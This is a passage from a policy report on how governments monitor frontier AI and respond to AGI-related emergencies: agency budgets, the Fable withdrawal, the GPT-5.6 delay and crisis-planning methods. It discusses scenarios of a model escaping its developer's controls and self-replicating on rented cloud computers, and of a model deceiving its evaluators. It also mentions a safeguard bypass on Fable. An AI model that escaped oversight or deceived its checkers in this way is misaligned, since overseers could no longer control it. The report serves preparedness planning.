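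Each government could check some of this. It could place test calls to see whether anyone answers, and if the other side warned of an escaped agent, it could search its own networks for traces. But if no warning came, it couldn't tell whether that meant nothing had happened. The military promise would be harder to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step.

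Like any incident reporting system, the channel would miss an AGI that caused no accident. The dialogue could cover such progress, but exchanging test methods is a much smaller step than exchanging the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that September's modest agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Whether watching a rival calms a race

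Supporters of close monitoring can point to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. Good intelligence removed one reason for alarm, though the American build-up continued. Regular contact between governments may also reduce alarm. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get used to speaking to each other before an emergency. McGuire also sees dialogue as a way to build confidence.

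Close monitoring may instead keep both countries racing. McGuire says that the United States is ahead, but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A published estimate that China is four months behind supports that belief in Beijing and gives American companies an argument against slowing down. Spying on a laboratory can also look like preparation for theft or sabotage, since an agent who can read test results might also be able to copy the model. Negele and colleagues warn that governments could respond to a rival's progress with export controls, cyberattacks or other threats.

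Accurate information about a rival's AI programme would calm two competing countries if each had overestimated the other, but would alarm them if one turned out to be closer to artificial general intelligence than anyone thought. Officials can't know in advance which it will do. The stronger reason to monitor is that neither country would keep to a limit on AI development for long if it couldn't tell whether the other was cheating. A race is therefore harder to stop without good monitoring, even though monitoring sometimes intensifies it.

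### What intelligence services would have to change

Intelligence services learned to follow nuclear programmes by looking for reactors, enrichment plants and test sites. Seismometers in other countries detect underground explosions, so a state can hardly test a large bomb in secret. AI development produces no comparable signal. A model could start doing most of its developer's research during an ordinary working week, and the building would look the same from above.

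Work on data centres is still useful here, because analysts who can estimate the number of chips at a foreign site can work out how large a training run, or how many research agents, the site could support. To find out which it is running, they would need a human source, intercepted messages or access to its computers.

Staff become a less dependable source of intelligence as automation advances. Today an intelligence service can count a laboratory's researchers, see whom the laboratory hires and try to recruit one of them. If AI agents did most of the work, fewer people would know what was happening, and a laboratory could expand its research without hiring anyone. The agents' extensive logs would help a service that could break into the laboratory's network, but they might run to millions of pages, and the service would need its own AI to read them in time.

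Governments would also have less warning. A new data centre can give a year's notice, but a better training method may be a few pages of text that a laboratory can use the same day. Intelligence services can tell ministers which countries have the chips to attempt AGI, and perhaps which have made it a priority. They are much less likely to learn promptly that a country has succeeded, so governments should plan as if a rival's best model is better than anything it has released.

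## Staff, money and independence of the monitoring bodies

Testing new checkpoints every few weeks, checking developers' figures and following foreign laboratories would all take skilled staff. Of the bodies that do some of this work now, UK AISI has the most money and the EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. CAISI, the US body, has little money or legal power, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

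### Three bodies compared

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so its resources are greater than its budget alone.

The American figures are less clear. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in 2024, but CNAS thinks NIST may have committed closer to $6 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the American centre has a few dozen.

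CNAS reports that the EU AI Office started with about $54 million and had more than 100 experts by late 2025. The money was a one-off sum, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two bodies' yearly budgets.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 100 experts |
| Funding | £66 million a year, before new money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | About $54 million to start |
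| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, before and after release | By legal demand, if the AI Act covers the model |
| Publication | Regular test results and research | Model assessments largely halted since June 2026 | The Commission must list models with systemic risk |

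### Six times or eight times

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Both figures can be right because they count the American money differently.

CNAS converts the British budget to $88 million. Transformer divides the British budget by $15 million, which is the $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News counts only the money from Congress.

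| What counts as the American budget | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Money from Congress alone | $10 million | 8.8 |
| CNAS's lower estimate for 2024 | $6 million | 14.7 |

The centre's yearly $10 million is a better guide to what it can rely on than the loan, which comes from a federal fund for modernising government computers and which NIST normally has to repay. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of the loan and repaid 20 percent. CNAS could not tell which account the repayments came from. If they came out of the $10 million, the centre had even less to spend.

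None of these ratios is a like-for-like comparison, because UK AISI also researches ways to make AI safer and gives grants to outside researchers. The difference in spending on testing alone may be smaller.

The overall gap is likely to grow. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the British government would invest another £120 million in UK AISI, without saying over how many years. Spread over three years, this would raise the yearly budget to £106 million. In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed when a committee considered the bill in June. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but according to Transformer it had little chance of passing in full in the current Congress. Even if it passed,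 Congress would have to approve the money separately.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information reported the invitation, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises its report.

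In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the testing agreements the centre had announced that month. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. However, NIST later released the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that the centre had made with UK AISI.

The centre kept testing models over the summer, but its work seems to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

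The centre took its present name after the president's order of 29 September on "Super Intelligence". A few days later, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has the job of coordinating federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. It can bring agencies together, but it can't by itself make a developer hand over a model or answer questions, and a later president could abolish it without Congress. Its usefulness for monitoring will depend on the powers its leaders hold through their other jobs. Clayton, for example, could ask intelligence agencies to share what they know about foreign AI programmes with the centre's testers.

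On 12 October Reuters reported on a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director at that point.

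### Closeness to the president

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others reply that being close to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

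Britain's experience lends the reply some support. In July UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had come from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. The institute feeds its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities each, and the American centre with none. (The centre may have reported some privately.)

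Some of this influence depends on who holds which job, and a change of government can undo it. The institute can still reach the prime minister directly. On 30 November Downing Street published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham the day before.

The bigger difference is that UK AISI regularly publishes its results, so outsiders can compare its conclusions with other evidence. If the White House softened one of CAISSI's unpublished assessments, hardly anyone outside government would know. ABC News reports fears of interference but no known case, and the halt in publication makes those fears hard to disprove. The removal of a director after four days also gives his successors a reason to be careful about delivering bad news.

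Congress could reduce the risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each assessment. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing role into law, which should make the centre harder for an administration to dismantle. The Act would also commission a study on moving the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. The Department of Energy already has national-security staff and supercomputers, but the War Department is a large customer for AI, so moving the centre there could create a different conflict of interest.

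A body that publishes its results may still not be accountable to legislators. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet a House of Commons committee, then suggested a date when Members would be away for the party conferences. The committee wanted the institute's evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. Parliament needs this kind of advice before AGI arrives, but a body that spends most of its time with developers and ministers may not prioritise providing it.

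### Testing without the power to insist

The minister for AI said in a written answer to Parliament that UK AISI recommends ways to reduce the risks it finds (Narayan, 2026). It can't order a company to adopt them.

In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that UK AISI's pre-release tests had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister answered that existing law already made some of those images illegal. Both had a point, because the police can enforce a ban on certain images after the harm is done, but a testing body with no say over release can't prevent that harm.

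The pressure increased after the attack on Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what duty companies had to report such incidents.

Giving UK AISI legal powers could weaken some of the trust it relies on, because developers may speak more freely to a research partner than to a body that could fine them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The government could try to avoid this problem by giving a separate regulator the power to demand access and keeping UK AISI as its technical adviser. Companies would still know that their answers could reach the regulator, but they would be legally required to answer.

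The American proposals stop well short of this. The Great American AI Act would have the centre license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. By comparison, the US government crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards that manufacturers have to meet.

The testing bodies also recruit from the companies they test. Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, and Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, led alignment work at OpenAI. Onwurah wrote in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

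Companies can also contribute services. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, reports that Britain's new biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The initiative is separate from UK AISI, but a testing body that accepted help on that scale would find it harder to criticise its donors, or at least to convince the public that it was willing to criticise them.

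### What money could buy quickly

CNAS recommends giving the American centre $59.2 million a year. Personnel would take $34.2 million, contracts, grants, events and travel $20 million, and computing $5 million. The personnel figure covers 100 people at an average salary of $190,000, plus 30 percent for benefits and 50 percent for overheads:

$190,000 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.50) = $342,000 per person

The hundred posts include ten for cyber experts, ten for biology experts and twenty for general scientists. Another ten are for people who would look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models. No post is specifically for measuring how far AI has automated AI research, though some of the general scientists could do it. The plan would fix the centre's staff shortage but might not fill its largest gap in readiness for AGI.

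Computing is the easiest shortage to fix. Running GPT-6.2 Astra once on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so $5 million would pay for almost 30,000 runs. But the much longer tasks needed to test AGI would cost more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If each run cost a hundred times as much, $5 million would pay for about 300, which is not many to divide among several developers and dozens of tasks.

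Governments can hire some people quickly, especially if not every recruit has to be a leading researcher. A security tester or statistician can learn to evaluate models by working alongside experienced staff. Training also helps officials outside the testing bodies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a course that Wallich developed with a colleague at UK AISI, which has reached more than 400 civil servants. Wallich warns that public bodies' staff and investment in AI safety are not growing as fast as private AI research.

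### Pay, clearances and trust

Competing for leading researchers is harder. The best-paid AI evaluation post in NIST's 2025 budget request carried a salary of $164,000. In November 2025 OpenAI advertised a job on its evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares. CNAS's proposed average of $190,000 is just below the maximum on the main federal pay scale, so even a well-funded centre would pay less than the bottom of OpenAI's range.

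If Congress let the centre pay each of its 100 staff $370,000, with the same benefits and overheads, personnel would cost $66.6 million and the whole centre $91.6 million, only slightly more than UK AISI's present budget. The US government could afford that, but Congress would have to exempt the centre from the normal pay limits as well as increase its budget, and the staff would still have no shares.

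Lower pay matters partly because it makes people leave. If each employee stays two years, and recruitment and security checks then leave the post empty for six months, a fifth of posts would be empty at any time. If employees stayed four years, only about a ninth would be empty, and more of the staff would remember how the previous generation of tests had failed.

Security clearances could cause much of that delay. The NSA-led programme for testing cyber capabilities is classified, so an evaluator without clearance can't see the details. More investigators would shorten the queue, but they would still need time to check a researcher who had lived in several countries or worked with foreign colleagues, as many AI researchers have.

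CNAS suggests easing the hiring bottleneck by using specialists from federally funded research centres, one of which already runs a cybersecurity centre with NIST. CNAS wants such centres only to supplement the government's own experts, which is sensible because officials who rely entirely on contractors can't easily tell when a contractor is wrong.

Developers' willingness to cooperate can also disappear quickly. CNAS reports that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation. Giving test results the same legal protection as honest incident reports might change that advice, though a larger testing budget would not. Requiring every developer to take part might also change it, because a careful company would no longer look more dangerous than a rival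 that had tested less.

### Institutions in 24 countries

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a team led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) made a broader assessment of how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI. The team used public information up to 31 August 2026 to rate each country on 22 indicators in six areas. The percentages below are the share of ratings in each area that reached the top two levels, which indicate relatively stable arrangements.

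| Area | Ratings in the top two levels | Weakest indicator, and countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy: 7 of 24 |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity: 6 of 24 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and joint exercises: 7 of 24 |
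| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses: 6 of 24 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment and permissions: 5 of 24 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models: 5 of 24 |

The percentages imply that countries reached the top levels in 58 percent of ratings for laws, standards and coordination between agencies, compared with 29 percent for resources and the ability to carry out policy. Passing a law or naming a responsible agency is evidently easier than giving that agency enough staff.

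Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring risks, but only around 40 percent had them for responding to incidents, restoring systems and learning from what went wrong. At least six countries therefore had stable arrangements for monitoring risks but not for dealing with incidents.

The assessment is a rough guide. It relies on public documents, so it can miss a secret response plan or credit a country for an office that exists but does little. It also excludes military AI. The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, published the assessment, and the contributors include staff from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. None of the 22 indicators specifically measures whether a government can tell how much of a developer's research is done by AI, so a country could score well and still be unprepared for AGI.

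Britain has started to fund incident response as well as testing. Its October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could act on UK AISI's warnings if it also gets the authority to enter a company's systems or order an operator to shut down an agent.

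## From warning to action

A warning about AGI has no effect until it reaches an official who understands it and can order a response. Governments have put more effort into producing warnings than into deciding which officials should receive them and what those officials may do.

### A model that copies itself

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials can plan for an event without knowing how likely it is. Its example is an unreleased model that gets past its developer's controls and copies itself to computers it has rented from a cloud company. Officials can ask who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The answers for the United States in late 2026 are not reassuring.

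The developer has the best chance of noticing the escape, because a copy of the model has to leave its network. But OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the escaped model began with one copy and the number doubled every day, there would be 512 copies after nine days, using 4,096 chips at eight chips per copy. The model would have to pay for those chips, and the cloud company might notice a new customer with a bill that size, or might assume it was another fast-growing start-up.

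No federal agency is clearly responsible for the problem. Any report required by California's law could take 15 days and would go to the state's emergency office. CAISSI can test models but can't give orders. The NSA, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA could each claim part of the case, and the president's Super Intelligence Force has no legal authority to settle a disagreement between them.

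Whoever took charge would need help from the cloud companies, from foreign governments if any copies were running abroad, and from the developer's engineers, who know what the model can do and how to recognise its activity.

To stop the copies, someone has to switch off the computers they run on. The quickest way would be for the developer to ask the cloud company, which would probably agree, but this depends on the developer admitting the escape and the cloud company believing it. If either refused, the government would need the power to demand customer records and order a shutdown. If the model had rented computers in another country, the government would also need that country's help. An official who lacked those powers could do little more than ask for cooperation, even after learning of the escape within an hour.

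### The gaps in 2024 and what has changed

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three emergencies. It looks separately at detection, escalation (getting a warning to senior officials who grasp its importance) and response.

The emergency scenario closest to AGI begins at a company whose AI already makes its research two to three times as fast. A new model raises that to about ten times. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive the people checking it, and the safety team asks for a pause. Managers refuse because they fear a less careful rival. Over the following days or months, the researchers stop understanding the experiments and lose control of the model. Some employees are alarmed enough to tell the government but don't know whom to contact. The scenario's starting point no longer looks far off, since METR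 reportedly estimated in November 2026 that progress at one lab had about doubled.

In another scenario the developer does pause, but a foreign state steals the model, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without safeguards. In the last scenario, the developer of an open-weight model adds safeguards against biological weapons, but someone finds a cheap way around them within a few months. In both cases Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, because a government can't recall a stolen or published model.

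They found gaps at every stage. The Biden administration's reporting requirement covered formal safety tests, so a developer that noticed something worrying in ordinary work would not have had to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not have known whom to tell, and a senior official might not have seen why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even an official who saw the danger would have had no detailed plan to follow.

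Wasil and colleagues say that in the first 48 hours of the research emergency, the government should halt the model's development, secure its parameters and assemble AI and security experts. They speculate that it would later probably nationalise the most advanced AI development and explore a verifiable agreement with China. Officials who first discussed such drastic steps during the emergency would have little time to find out whether the steps were legal or feasible.

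The table compares some of the paper's proposals with what the public record shows in late 2026. Classified arrangements may exist as well.

| Proposal in 2024 | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers | Talks between officials and developers when a model is being tested | A fixed schedule, and questions about how far AI is speeding up research |
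| A hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency | State reporting portals and protection for some whistleblowers | A federal line, which CSET has since proposed again |
| Resident inspectors, as at nuclear plants | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host embedded evaluators | Inspectors who answer to the government |
| An emergency preparedness unit | The Super Intelligence Force | Powers in law, and a clear duty to plan for emergencies |
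| Contact with other countries about urgent threats | The US–China incident channel | Agreed triggers and procedures |

The hotline would be the easiest to set up. The government could add trained staff to a line that CISA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security already runs. The emergency unit would take longer, because Wasil and colleagues want it to forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in touch with developers, write response plans and alert the president. They modelled it on the White House office for pandemic preparedness. They also recommend regular drills. A drill could be as simple as an agency calling every number on its contact list one Sunday evening to see who answers.

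### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government acted against a frontier model within about a day of a warning. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

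The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Officials told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that they had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. Officials described the export controls as a last resort (Fortune, 2026).

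Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts.

### How much the technical finding mattered

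*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government believed the bypass gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce what attackers could do.

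Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government could have checked it. The older models were already available, and CAISI, as the American centre was then called, had staff who could run the comparison. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the new model days before the order. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, three days after the models went offline. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

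Officials also had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. It had fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though David Sacks, a presidential adviser, denied that this was behind the order. After the government approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more. Officials suspected one, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, say the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's finding triggered the decision, but officials' existing concerns may have been the main cause.

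The Commerce Department used a power that Congress had designed for other purposes when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied, so the dispute did not show whether the power would survive a legal challenge.

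The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. A weakness in the old safeguards had prompted the order, but the company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so Anthropic is the only public source for this claim.

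The government got commitments from Anthropic in return. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes, via Reuters, a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on releasing future models. No federal law required these commitments.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

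OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) notes that the company described the step as voluntary but didn't want it to become the long-term default. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the model would go on general release two days later.

A source described this to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that the president's June order rules out compulsory licensing. Both descriptions may be fair, since OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had just seen the government force a competitor's best model off the market.

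Technical evidence probably had more influence here than in the Fable case. Officials had seen what GPT-5.6 could do before they made their request, the restriction was easy to reverse, and testing came before the wider release. But Transformer considers CAISI peripheral to this decision too. Neither case had a published threshold, so another developer could not have known which test result would lead to a delay and which to a ban.

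Both decisions concerned cyber capabilities in models that companies wanted to sell. An AGI that a developer kept for its own research would be harder to restrain with the same tools. A request to delay the launch would have no effect because the developer would not be planning one. An export-control letter could keep foreign researchers away from the model, which might slow the company, but its American staff and thousands of AI agents could continue working.

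### Deciding on a response in advance

An if-then commitment is meant to replace this kind of improvisation. Developers have adopted such rules voluntarily, but crossing one developer's threshold triggers only that developer's own measures. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that companies will accept the disadvantages of acting alone, and note that under Anthropic's current policy, any slowdown depends on what its rivals verifiably do.

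A government's rule would have to specify an official, a legal power and a deadline. For the escaped model, the rule might require a named agency to act if a developer can't account for every copy within 24 hours. The agency would order cloud companies to search for the missing copies and suspend the accounts running them. Legislators would have to give the agency that power beforehand, and they could also debate the harm to innocent customers before an emergency.

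AI research automation is a harder case, because there may be no single event to react to. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) responded with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues. The paper proposes thresholds for the research activities most likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

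This differs from a ban because the company could keep all its staff and chips. Suppose the threshold were 50 percent of research compute and a company's agents were using 60 percent on the riskiest work. The company could comply by moving a sixth of the agents' compute to safety research. The government would need reliable figures, which it doesn't have today, on how the company divides its compute. Companies might also relabel their work as safety research, since research into how a model reasons can make the model both safer and more capable.

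In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They see evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They worry that government would regulate badly, but also that a government with no plan would respond to public anger with something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

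For that reason, they recommend only measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never became a serious risk. The measures must not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Most of the 23 recommendations prepare for a decision on pacing without requiring one. They include better information, tools for verifying international agreements, and stronger defences against AI-driven disruption.

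Of the bills discussed, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a legal trigger for AGI. It would require a report on any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. Under either bill, the government would learn that something had happened but would still have to decide what to do.

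### The case against fixed triggers

A trigger can delay action as well as speed it up. If a rule takes effect only above a certain threshold, anyone who would lose from it has a reason to argue that the threshold is wrong or that nobody has reached it. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action. Officials may also feel unable to act on an obvious danger because it falls just below the threshold. A company close to a threshold also has a reason to measure less carefully.

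Fixed triggers would also produce false alarms. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. For every 100 models, it would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 harmless ones, so about a third of the alarms would be real. If a rule withdrew every flagged model from sale, most of the models withdrawn would be harmless, and governments would soon stop enforcing the rule.

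The usual solution to an unreliable alarm is to choose a first response that does little harm if the alarm is false. A flagged model could automatically get two more weeks of testing and a limited release, much like GPT-5.6, and only a second, independent finding would justify withdrawing it. This works less well for an escaped model, because waiting for a second finding could do more harm than responding to a false alarm. The best response therefore depends on how quickly the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

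Governments can also set a decision procedure without agreeing on the number. Congress could name the official who decides, guarantee that official access to CAISSI's test results, and require the official to give a written reason within a few days. Any emergency order could expire after 30 days unless Congress or a court extended it. Such a law would have covered the Fable decision, even though nobody foresaw that Amazon would find a weakness within two days of launch.

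### Risks that British planners leave out

Agreeing on a response is easier if planners have already considered the emergency. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public risk register, ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials think have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a given year. The paper takes these limits partly from sources published in 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ.

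A two-year horizon is short compared with the time a government needs to prepare. If officials expected AGI in four years, they would leave it out of the assessment for the first two. If a new law then took eighteen months to pass, they would have six months left to set up an agency and hire its staff.

The likelihood floor makes sense for a government that can't prepare for everything, but it creates a different problem. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but no AGI has ever escaped, so they would have to rely on shaky guesses. If one expert put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the choice of expert would determine whether the risk entered the assessment.

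The public register also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, not as a possible emergency. Mengesha and colleagues say this leaves only one way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the British government could respond to emergencies. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, but no department is responsible for working out which of them an AI crisis would require.

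### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues would start from what a government must be able to do, as defence planners have done for decades. This would avoid the narrow focus on one threat that left Britain prepared for influenza rather than COVID-19.

The planners first build a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated in few hands, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The three features give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each. This is meant to prevent the kind of bias seen in an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

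They then list capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target. "Contain" and "compute", for example, make the ability to cut off a model's computers. The paper has 65 of these pairs. For every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

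They also score its effectiveness (E) and its side effects (X) from 1 to 3. Each scenario has a severity score (S), where 3 means a threat to humanity's existence.

A government can then apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities. For example, suppose raters give the escaped-model scenario the highest severity (S = 3). They decide that the power to shut down rented computers is needed, has no substitute, and would be highly effective (E = 3), but would have significant side effects because innocent customers would lose service (X = 2).

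| Decision rule | What a capability needs | Does the shutdown power qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Needed, E of at least 2, X of at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | E of 3, X of at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | E of at least 2, X of 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | No substitute, E of at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | No substitute, E of at least 2, S of 3 | Yes |

Planners repeat this for every scenario and count how often each capability qualifies. A capability that scores well under most rules is worth having even if ministers disagree about how cautious to be.

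### What the pilot found

The researchers tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, and no capability received more than two ratings, so the results illustrate the method better than they measure any government's needs.

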